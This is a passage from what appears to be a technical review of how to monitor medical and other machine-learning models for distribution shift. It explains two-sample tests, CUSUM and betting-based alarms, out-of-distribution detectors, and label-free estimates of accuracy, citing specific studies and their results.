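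Researchers monitored a model that looks for 14 findings. One test applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to 512 image features from an autoencoder, another applied it to the model's 14 outputs, and a third applied it to the features and outputs together. For the pandemic experiment, they repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another that began 30 days after the first ended. If too few patients came in during a period, they extended it until they had 500 images.

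The model's average AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave. The combined test raised an alarm for the arrival of COVID-19 and again for the end of the wave, though with a delay. Both the reference and the window moved forward in time, so the test measured recent change rather than distance from the training data.

A stable AUROC offers limited reassurance. The 14 findings did not include COVID-19 itself, so the model could score well without distinguishing the new disease from other causes of the same shadows. Averaging over findings also hides changes in individual scores. When Kore and colleagues varied the share of patients from each hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

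They also created artificial shifts by replacing part of the new batch with patients from one group. They varied the batch size for only one of these shifts, an increase in the share of men. With 500 images in each batch, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half of the new batch with images from men. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they replaced 40%. If about half of the ordinary patients were men, that replacement would have raised the share of men to about 70%.

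Results for other patient groups varied widely at 4,000 images. The combined test detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% addition to detect patients over 65. Young adults made up only 6% of the original population, so a 5% addition nearly doubled their share. But rarity does not explain the whole pattern, because the tests detected added inpatients, the largest patient class, better than added outpatients. Kore and colleagues could not explain the differences.

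The study ran many tests across groups, amounts and methods, and did not correct these p-values for multiple comparisons. Without any shift, about one test in 20 would still give a p-value below 0.05. The researchers repeated each sampling ten times, so a single lucky draw is less likely to explain the results, but the exact point at which a curve crosses 0.05 deserves little weight.

Detecting a shift like this doesn't always require 4,000 images. Roschewitz and colleagues always detected a fall in the share of women from 51% to 25% with 1,000 chest X-rays, using features from a self-supervised encoder. Their shift was somewhat larger and their X-rays came from another hospital, but the encoder probably explains much of the difference in sample size.

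A shift can make an audit misleading even if the model performs as well as before on each kind of patient. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that keeps checking a fixed mix of cases after its population has changed. Suppose that 8% of a model's alarms are wrong for men and 20% for women, and the hospital audits 90 alarms for men and ten for women each month. The audit gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the proportions reverse, so that nine in ten alarms are for women, the true rate is 18.8%, but an audit of the old mix still gives 9.2%. If an input test detected the shift, the hospital would know to choose a new sample.

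### Detectable, task-relevant and harmful shifts

An alarm shows that a shift is *detectable* in some representation. The shift is *task-relevant* if it changes information the model uses to produce its outputs, and *harmful* if it worsens a stated measure of performance. Badea and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these properties.

One study used two public chest X-ray classifiers and altered 2,000 images in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, such as blur, rotation and added brightness, at three strengths each. One monitor applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the classifier's internal representation, compressed from 1,024 numbers to 64. Another applied MMD to the raw outputs for five findings, before they were converted into probabilities.

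They also changed the representation directly, in a way that could not affect the outputs. The last layer of each classifier computes every output as a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers. If an output were simply a + b, adding 5 to a and subtracting 5 from b would change the representation and leave the output the same. In general, if W is the table of weights, h the representation and c a constant, any change δ with Wδ = 0 has no effect:

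W(h + δ) + c = Wh + c

Each representation has 1,024 numbers and each classifier has only 18 outputs, so many directions satisfy this condition. In each classifier, Badea and colleagues moved the representations three distances along one of these directions. The outputs stayed the same apart from rounding error. Representation monitoring raised an alarm in all six cases, and output monitoring in none.

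Ordinary changes to images also lay largely in directions that could not affect the five outputs. In the typical image condition, these directions accounted for about 87% of the squared change in the representation. Across all conditions and both classifiers, representation monitoring raised an alarm 97% of the time and output monitoring 52% of the time. Each method raised only one or two false alarms per classifier in 30 comparisons of unaltered reference images.

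The main measure of harm was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. To find out which signals predicted harm, Badea and colleagues fitted a simple formula to nine kinds of change in one classifier and used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other. Predictions based on the shift in the average output probability had a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average harm. Two other signals based on outputs were also more accurate than guessing the average after correction for multiple comparisons, but neither signal from the compressed representation was.

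The ranking reversed for losses in AUROC and in the F1 score at a fixed threshold. MMD on the representation predicted these losses best, and the shift in average probability did worse than guessing the average loss. This is probably because the Brier score depends directly on the probabilities, while AUROC depends only on their order. These further comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that an operator has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a monitor.

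Both classifiers had fallen short of the average AUROC of 0.75 that the study's protocol required, reaching 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol did not cover this case, so the researchers kept both classifiers and narrowed their claims. The intervention that left the outputs unchanged is based on algebra and would also work in a good classifier. The results on predicting harm are less certain, because stronger classifiers might respond differently to the same images.

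In an exploratory follow-up, Badea and colleagues used two newer networks with average AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772. Representation monitoring again detected all six changes that did not affect the outputs, and output monitoring again detected none. In the image conditions, representation monitoring raised alarms in 57 of 60 cases, although the median increase in the Brier score was at most 0.0006. When the researchers shifted the outputs by a fixed amount, the Brier score got worse at the two larger settings and output monitoring raised an alarm each time, but representation monitoring missed all of these changes.

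If only the representation has changed, staff can therefore check the scanner settings and where the images came from. If the outputs have changed too, staff have more reason to review cases or obtain labels.

### Separating prevalence shift from covariate shift

After an alarm, the operator still has to find out whether prevalence or the images have changed, and the outputs alone may not show which. Consider a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity that flagged 34% of patients when prevalence was 30%. It now flags 14%. If p is the new prevalence and images within each class look the same as before, then:

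0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.14

The solution is p = 5%. But a new scanner that makes diseased lungs look healthier could also reduce the share of flagged patients to 14% with no change in prevalence, in which case the estimate would be wrong.

Roschewitz and colleagues use image features to check the explanation. They estimate the new prevalence from the outputs by a more elaborate method than this equation, and then proceed as follows:

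1. They resample the labelled reference set so that its prevalence matches the estimate. In the example, they would draw a set with 5% diseased images.
2. They compare the features of this adjusted set with those of the new images. If the earlier difference is no longer significant, they attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
3. If the features still differ, covariate shift must be present, so they compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the adjustment and no longer do, they conclude that prevalence has changed as well. Otherwise they conclude that the shift is covariate shift alone.

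They tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations, it correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixtures of the two.

Before publication, one reviewer doubted that an encoder would capture every characteristic that might shift, and asked why hospitals could not simply monitor patient and scanner records. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that such records cannot reveal a change in prevalence and cover only the variables someone thought to record. That is a good reason to use image features alongside the records, but the encoder may still miss the effect of a new scanner, and the procedure may then wrongly attribute the shift to prevalence. A small batch can lead to the same error, because a difference may exist even when it is no longer significant.

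The procedure also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, since both count as covariate shift. It has no category for concept shift, because detecting that would require labels.

### Monitoring for months without constant false alarms

A 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable for a test that is run once. If a hospital ran the test on a separate batch each week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Sequential methods control false alarms over the whole period. They can also combine weak evidence from many batches, none of which would trigger an alarm by itself.

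*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends control charts for this purpose, which factories have long used to monitor production. One such chart, the cumulative sum or *CUSUM*, adds up deviations from the normal level. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, apply it to a daily measure x of how far a hospital's images are from the training data. For increases in x, the chart's value on day i is:

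Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

Here μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. On a normal day S tends to fall by k, but never below zero. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, commonly four standard deviations. With these values, if x rises permanently by one standard deviation, S gains half a standard deviation a day on average and reaches the threshold after about eight days. A second chart detects decreases.

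A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, the pair of charts gives a false alarm about every 170 days. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations extends this to about 465 days, but increases the average delay in detecting the same shift from eight days to about ten. In simulations by Zamzmi and colleagues, CUSUM detected a change from adult to child chest X-rays within a day. That is a large shift, and subtler ones would take longer to detect.

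In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used CUSUM charts to monitor the outputs of two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images from Britain's National Health Service. For each finding, they predicted how often the tool should report it given the patients' age and sex, and charted evidence that the odds of a report had doubled or halved. They set each threshold using 5,000 simulated runs with no change, so that a chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

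Across 898 images at one site, four findings gave a signal. The researchers ran a separate chart for each finding, tool and direction of change without correcting for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. Forty such charts would give about two false alarms on average. The researchers could not analyse the second site because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days.

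A different approach can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that treats monitoring as a betting game. For each new case, the method measures how badly the model's prediction fits the correct answer and finds the share of reference cases that fit at least as badly. This share is a p-value, and if nothing has changed, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who suspects the model is getting worse starts with $1 and bets that the p-values will be small. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p each time.

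When nothing has changed, the average of 1.5 − p is 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. The chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1%, because otherwise the gambler could stop at $100 and make a profit on average. An alarm set to go off at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. If the model does get worse, the money can grow quickly. For example, repeated p-values of 0.1 would multiply it by 1.4 each time, taking it past $100 on the fourteenth case.

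In experiments with that 1% limit, Prinster and colleagues changed the relationship between inputs and correct answers in three datasets. Their method's average delay was between 116 and 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracked the model's errors. The method needs the correct answer for each case, so a hospital that waits weeks for biopsy results would have to add that wait to the delay.

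WATCH is also designed to avoid alarms about harmless shifts. It runs a second betting game on the inputs alone, and when that game indicates a change, it starts giving the reference cases importance weights that match the new mix of inputs. In a test on medical spending data, the mix of patients changed after the 500th of 3,000 cases, but the model's prediction ranges still contained the correct answer at least 90% of the time. The unweighted method raised an alarm and WATCH did not. With weighting, the 1% limit also depends on the weights being accurate, so an alarm may mean that the correct answers have changed or that the new inputs are too unlike the old ones for weighting to work. A later version of the paper adds a condition missing from the general theorem, which the researchers report does not affect these experiments.

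If only the game that uses correct answers raises an alarm, Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept shift. If both games raise an alarm, they diagnose a covariate shift too severe for the weights to handle. But a hospital that bought a new scanner in the month it changed its definition of disease would also see both alarms. It would still have to examine some of the new cases to learn whether the correct answers had changed.

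## Detectors for single unusual inputs

A test on a batch of scans may show that a hospital's inputs have changed, but staff still have to decide whether to rely on the model for the next patient. A *detector* for off-distribution inputs scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. If the input looks too unusual, the system declines to answer or refers the case to a person.

Developers can set the threshold using only familiar inputs, which are held-out examples from the training distribution. Suppose a clinic accepts that 5% of its familiar scans will be sent to a specialist unnecessarily. It scores 1,000 familiar scans and sets the threshold so that the detector flags the 50 most unusual-looking ones. The detector will then flag about 5% of later familiar scans. The clinic can't tell from this test how many unfamiliar scans the detector will catch, because the 1,000 scans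 included none.

To test a detector, researchers mix familiar inputs with inputs from other datasets, which they count as off-distribution. They usually report AUROC, with the off-distribution inputs as the positive cases. Another common measure is the *false-alarm rate at 95% detection*, the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the off-distribution ones. This is usually abbreviated FPR@95, but some papers use that abbreviation for the share of off-distribution inputs that pass when 95% of familiar inputs pass.

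### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the model's confidence in its own answer. A classifier computes a number, or *logit*, for each class, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these, the *maximum softmax probability*:

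s(x) = maxₖ P(y = k | x)

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 and logits of 14, 11 and 10 both give a maximum probability of 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The *energy score*, −log Σₖ exp(logitₖ), also depends on the overall size of the logits. It is −4.1 in the first case and −14.1 in the second, and an input with lower energy counts as more familiar.

Other detectors measure distance in representation space. The *Mahalanobis* score uses the training data to find the average representation μ_c of each class c, and a table Σ of how the features vary together within classes. For a new input with representation h, the score is:

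s(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which training inputs vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a departure of 0.5 from the class average adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first feature and 25 for the second. Nearest-neighbour detectors don't use class averages; they use the distance to, say, the tenth-closest training input.

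A *density model* estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, and the detector flags inputs with low estimated probability. By 2019, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, among others, had found that such models can assign higher probability to images from a different dataset than to images of the kind they trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the models' reliance on correlations between nearby pixels instead of on what a picture shows. The paper reports the same failure in a newer image generator, which could not distinguish photographs of textures from the ImageNet photographs it had trained on.

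A high density also doesn't mean that an input is common. The densest point of a standard bell curve in 10,000 dimensions is its centre, yet almost every draw lies about 100 units away from it. Whether a detector flags the centre as abnormal depends on which features someone has chosen to check. A detector that checks distance from the centre would flag it, but one that checks the average of the 10,000 coordinates would not, because that average is close to zero for ordinary draws too.

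Density models can detect large changes. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that one such detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 for scans of other organs, but only 0.70 for other patient populations and 0.68 for other diagnoses.

The fourth approach is to train on sample outliers. *Outlier exposure* penalizes the model during training for assigning unequal class probabilities to an outlier. When Li and colleagues tried it, detection improved on most of their off-distribution datasets, though not on handwritten digits. However, the model's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%, because it had learned to be uncertain about too many inputs.

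Developers can instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. A retinal clinic can collect examples of most of the unusual inputs it is likely to receive, such as blurred photographs that an image-quality check would reject, but the operator of a general chatbot has no comparable list.

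### When unusual inputs are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when off-distribution inputs are rare, as happens with tests for a rare disease. Suppose 1% of 10,000 scans are off-distribution, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 unusual scans and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. The table gives the share of correct alarms for other cases, all with a 95% detection rate.

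| False-alarm rate | 10% of inputs unusual | 1% unusual | 0.1% unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 16% | 2% |
| 1% | 91% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 49% |

A detector may be worth having even if only 16% of its alarms are correct. A specialist who checks the 590 flagged scans will find 95 of the 100 unusual ones without looking through all 10,000. But for a chatbot that receives a million requests a day, the same detector would wrongly refuse or refer about 49,500 of them. AUROC ignores prevalence, so it does not show how many false alarms to expect.

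### Results on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three medical benchmarks comprising 14 datasets. Each benchmark starts with a classifier for a narrow task. One classifier distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes in tumour tissue, another names the instrument in video frames from gallbladder operations, and the third uses brain MRI to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. None of the detectors requires retraining the classifier.

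The researchers ranked the detectors on images that resemble the familiar ones but on which the classifier was likely to be unreliable, such as other types of tumour, other surgical instruments, or brains damaged by a stroke. These are the AUROCs for six of the 24, with the average false-alarm rate at 95% detection:

| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
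| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 12% |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 49% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 51% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 63% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 92% |
| Energy score | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 92% |

ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an input's representation deviates in directions where training inputs vary little. The paper is unclear about which version of FPR@95 it reports. The figures for individual tissues must be false alarm rates on familiar images, because they are multiples of 1/251 and that benchmark has 251 familiar test images.

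If 1% of inputs were off-distribution, about 7% of the top detector's alarms would be correct at these false-alarm rates, and about 2% of ViM's. The benchmarks have a very different mix of inputs. In the tissue benchmark, the average shifted or off-distribution dataset is 24 times as large as the familiar test set, so a detector that flagged every image would be right 96% of the time.

Detector rankings on natural photographs did not hold for medical images. Scores that use the classifier's outputs tended to do better on ImageNet, while scores that use the representation tended to do better on the medical images. ViM came closest to working on both, with an average AUROC of 0.72 on ImageNet. A hospital that picked its detector from a ranking on ordinary photographs would probably pick a poor one. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images form tighter clusters because they vary less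 and belong to fewer classes, but they did not test this.

The best result came from a detector that includes early layers of the network, which respond to edges and colours, so it is very good at detecting a new scanner or stain. But its AUROC fell to 0.72 and 0.74 on two of the other tumour types, whose images came from the same institute as the familiar ones, with the same scanner and staining protocol. Catching 95% of these new images meant flagging at least 84% of the familiar ones. As designed, the detector also needs some off-distribution examples for tuning, and the researchers took these from the same collections they later tested it on.

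A classifier can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In the surgical benchmark, the classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled familiar frames "Grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to frames from robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments it had never seen. Most of the pig surgery frames had representations near the Grasper class, which seems to have been the default for instruments that fitted no other class. The output-based detectors had an average AUROC of 0.34 on this dataset, so they usually rated an unfamiliar frame as less unusual than a familiar one.

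### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that such failures follow from what the scores measure. A distance score measures whether the representation is atypical, and a confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which class to choose. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. They constructed or collected cases where the two come apart:

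- A network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, since it had never needed to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.
- A small network learned to distinguish cars from trucks. It classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.
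- Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a model is rightly unsure which label to give them. Confidence scores separated these familiar photographs from off-distribution ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.
- A language model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was right 96% of the time. With a threshold that passed 95% of familiar pairs, about 95% of pairs from a collection of image captions passed too.

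A threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of off-distribution images, averaged across 14 image models and three datasets of such images.

To see how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on representations of familiar images and also of off-distribution images, which an ordinary detector never gets to train on. Even with the largest model they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest dataset stayed below 0.95. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for that representation, which is slightly too strong because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might separate the images better. Most detectors fell well short of the classifier. Keeping only the most informative directions in the representation raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC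 by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best for one off-distribution dataset made detection worse on others.

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) supports this point with fetal ultrasound images. Networks trained to identify the scanner were much better at detecting a large change in image quality. Networks trained to identify the anatomical view were by far the best at detecting one dataset of unfamiliar anatomy.

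Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) broadly agrees with Li and colleagues, but traces one benchmark's poor results to a class that was counted as off-distribution even though the model had trained on it. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91. Newer detectors also reach high scores. Using CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports 0.98 on one ImageNet benchmark, compared with 0.82 for the energy score. Li and colleagues accept that broad training helps, especially when it includes images like the off-distribution ones. Some of the test images may therefore be unfamiliar only to the final classifier, because the model underneath it has seen similar ones.

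### What familiar inputs alone can teach a detector

An example from Li and colleagues shows why a detector may need information about the off-distribution inputs. Familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and off-distribution inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate density model of the familiar inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high numbers gives 0.92, the best possible value, even though this is equivalent to using a very inaccurate density model centred far below 0.

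Now suppose the off-distribution inputs are centred on −2 instead. Flagging high numbers then gives an AUROC of 0.08. The familiar inputs are the same in both cases, so a detector that learns only from them cannot be the best for both. If the off-distribution inputs were centred on 10 or −10, they would barely overlap with the familiar ones, and flagging numbers far from 0 would work almost perfectly.

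Fang and several co-authors asked in 2022 whether off-distribution detection is learnable, meaning whether some method can get as close as desired to the best possible detector, given enough familiar examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) gives a necessary condition for learnability and uses it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. It also finds that some of the assumptions behind these theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by letting the number of examples required depend on the distributions involved. This is of limited use to a clinic that doesn't know what unusual scans will look like, because it can't tell whether it has enough examples.

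### Flagging likely errors instead

Perhaps detectors should look for likely mistakes, whether or not the input is off-distribution. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argued this before Li and colleagues published their critique. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. The classifier may correctly label an ape of a breed missing from its training data, and may mistake a bear of a familiar breed for an ape. A benchmark that rewards detecting unusual inputs could favour a detector that flags the ape and passes the bear, which is the opposite of what a user wants.

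One study proposes measuring the error rate among the cases a system still answers, averaged over all thresholds. For example, if a system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 of them wrong, its error rate at that threshold is 2%. The study compared methods from several research fields on corrupted images, new subtypes and new classes, and maximum softmax probability did best overall. That method came near the bottom in OpenMIBOOD, but the task there was to detect images from other sources, not errors.

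This aim makes some apparent failures look harmless. In the surgical benchmark, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.24 for frames with moderate smoke. But the researchers defined moderate smoke as smoke that left the instrument clearly visible, and the smoke was often far from it. If the classifier still named the instrument correctly, passing those frames was the right decision. The image captions also call for the same three answers as the language model's training data, so the model may have answered many of them correctly.

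Using confidence to detect errors instead of off-distribution inputs does not help with new classes, because every answer the model gives to an input from a new class is wrong. The dogs that looked like trucks and the unfamiliar instruments that looked like graspers were both errors and off-distribution inputs, and confidence failed to flag them.

Confidence can fail even when the classes stay the same. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) examines systems that answer only when they are confident, including one that detects cancer in images from a different hospital system. It compares their accuracy with that of an ideal system that answers the easiest cases first. As the covariate shift grew, the systems fell further below this ideal, and their confidence no longer picked out the easy cases. The paper recommends combining confidence thresholds with a more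 robust way of ranking cases or a separate check for distribution shift.

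## Estimating accuracy on new inputs without labels

Operators usually care about a shift because it affects the error rate. A clinic might keep using a model whose error rate had risen from 5% to 6%, but would probably withdraw it at 20%. An alarm from a two-sample test doesn't show how much the error rate has changed, and Badea and colleagues found that many detectable shifts do little harm.

The correct answers needed to measure a model's accuracy often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that learns of a default only months after making the loan. In the meantime, engineers track changes in the inputs, but these correlate only weakly with drops in performance.

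Several methods therefore try to predict accuracy from unlabelled inputs. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. This works if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. However, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network calibrated on old data is seldom calibrated on new data.

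### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which doesn't require calibrated probabilities. Suppose a clinic has ten labelled validation images and ten new unlabelled ones. The table lists each set in order of the model's confidence, highest first.

| Labelled images: confidence | Model correct? | New images: confidence |
|---|---|---|
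| 0.99 | yes | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.88 |
| 0.92 | yes | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | no | 0.77 |
| 0.86 | yes | 0.72 |
| 0.81 | yes | 0.68 |
| 0.74 | yes | 0.63 |
| 0.66 | no | 0.59 |
| 0.58 | yes | 0.55 |

1. The model is correct on eight of the ten labelled images, so its known accuracy is 80%.
2. The clinic chooses a threshold that 80% of the labelled images exceed. Any value between 0.66 and 0.74 will do, such as 0.70.
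3. Six of the ten new images exceed 0.70, so the estimated accuracy on new images is 60%.

The average confidence on the new images is 76%, so the two methods give quite different estimates. A real clinic would need far more than ten images.

The threshold does not separate correct answers from errors. Among the labelled images, the model is wrong on one image above it and right on one below it, and these two cases cancel out. In general:

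estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share of confident errors − share of unconfident correct answers

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) assumes that the share of new inputs above its confidence threshold equals the model's accuracy on them, as it does on the labeled data used to set the threshold. If six of ten new images are above the threshold, ATC estimates 60% accuracy. But if the model were wrong on three of those six and on all four of the others, its true accuracy would be 30%.

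Garg and colleagues tested average thresholded confidence (ATC) on image and language datasets, with shifts that included artificial corruptions, re-created test sets and new subpopulations. They found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. They also proved that unless the shift is restricted, estimating a classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new inputs. No method of estimating accuracy without labels is reliable under every kind of shift.

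This can happen with the earlier test, which went from flagging 34% of patients to flagging 14%. If only prevalence has changed, accuracy is still 90%. If instead only the mix of flagged and cleared patients has changed, so that 79% of flagged patients still have the disease and 95% of cleared patients are still healthy, accuracy is 0.14 × 0.79 + 0.86 × 0.95, or about 93%. The test results alone are compatible with both figures.

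### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Another group of estimators uses disagreement between models. Suppose developers train the same network many times with different random starting points, and 80% of these runs classify a certain kind of image as diseased. If 80% of such images really are diseased, a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. Two randomly chosen runs also disagree with probability 32%, so the operator can estimate the error rate by measuring how often runs disagree, which requires no labels. This again depends on calibration, here of the runs as a group. If all the runs make the same mistake on new images, they agree and the estimated error rate is too low.

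One way around this relies on a pattern in how models' accuracy changes between test sets. In 2019, Recht and colleagues re-created the ImageNet test set, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models were less accurate on the new photographs, but those that did best on the old test set generally did best on the new one, and a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy was close to a straight line. Miller and colleagues found similar lines for many other shifts and in 2021 named the pattern *accuracy-on-the-line*.

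Drawing that line requires labels for the new test set. In 2022, Baek and colleagues reported that the rate at which pairs of networks agree also tends to fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and position. They called this *agreement-on-the-line*. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of old images and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 66%. The line through these points is:

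new = 1.4 × old − 46

A model with 85% accuracy on the old images should then have about 73% on the new ones. In practice, researchers use many pairs and first rescale the percentages, which brings the relationship closer to a straight line.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found weaker relationships for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. Teney and colleagues later found real datasets in which the relationship reversed, so that models with better scores on familiar data did worse on new data. A developer who chose the model with the best test score would then choose one of the worst for the new setting. This could happen if some networks relied heavily on the colour of a stain that indicated tumours at the old hospitals but not at the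 new one. In 2024, Sanyal and colleagues showed that mislabelled training examples combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relationship.

An operator can check without labels whether agreement falls on a line. This check is useful because, in Baek and colleagues' experiments, accuracy tended to fall on a line when agreement did and not otherwise. That pattern may not hold for the next shift.

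### Disagreement among plausible models

Disagreement can also provide an alarm that responds mainly to harmful shifts. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, call their version D3M, for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. The last layer of the deployed network produces a probability distribution over logits instead of a single value for each. The operator can draw many alternative sets of answers from this distribution, and proceeds as follows:

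1. Take a batch of familiar held-out inputs, say 50, and draw many alternative sets of answers. Find the set that differs most from the deployed model's answers, and record the share of inputs on which it differs.
2. Repeat this with many familiar batches to learn how the maximum varies when nothing has changed.
3. Calculate the same maximum for 50 new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is higher than 90% of the familiar values.

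Monitoring requires neither new labels nor access to the training data, which is an advantage when privacy rules restrict the use of patient records.

The researchers prove guarantees for an idealized version of the method, which searches all the classifiers that do well on the training distribution for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. The proof covers tasks with two classes in which the correct answers do not change. The false-alarm rate is close to the chosen 10% if there is enough training data. With enough new inputs, the method is also highly likely to detect a harmful shift, but only if the maximum disagreement is greater on new inputs than on old ones. Otherwise detection is about as rare as false alarms, however many inputs the operator collects. A more accurate deployed model makes this failure less likely.

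In this proof, "harmful" means that some plausible classifier disagrees with the deployed model more often on new inputs than on old ones. If the correct labelling is one of the plausible classifiers, every real increase in errors is harmful in this sense. A change can also be harmful without increasing errors, because the deployed model may be right where the other classifiers disagree with it.

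Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which the converse would hold, but no real shift can satisfy it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the *total variation distance* between the old and new inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. Disagreement between two classifiers can never rise by more than that distance. A D3M alarm is therefore evidence that the model's answers have become less certain, but only experiments support the claim that they have also become less accurate.

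Those experiments are encouraging for some data. With batches of 50, D3M detected the shift between Camelyon17 hospitals 99% of the time. It detected a re-created version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 74% of the time, whereas black-box shift detection did so 12% of the time. For heart disease records from different hospitals, D3M's average was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring, detected the three shifts 96%, 83% and 82% of the time.

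The researchers also monitored a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. Its performance barely fell in the years after training, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on growing proportions of other age groups, its performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods detected the change.

### Combining input tests with output confidence

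*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) examined input shift and confidence side by side. The model, PathGen-CLIP, classifies a tissue image by comparing it with two phrases, one describing a tumour and the other normal tissue. The reference set was Camelyon17 images from three hospitals that shared a type of scanner. The other two hospitals in the dataset each had a different scanner.

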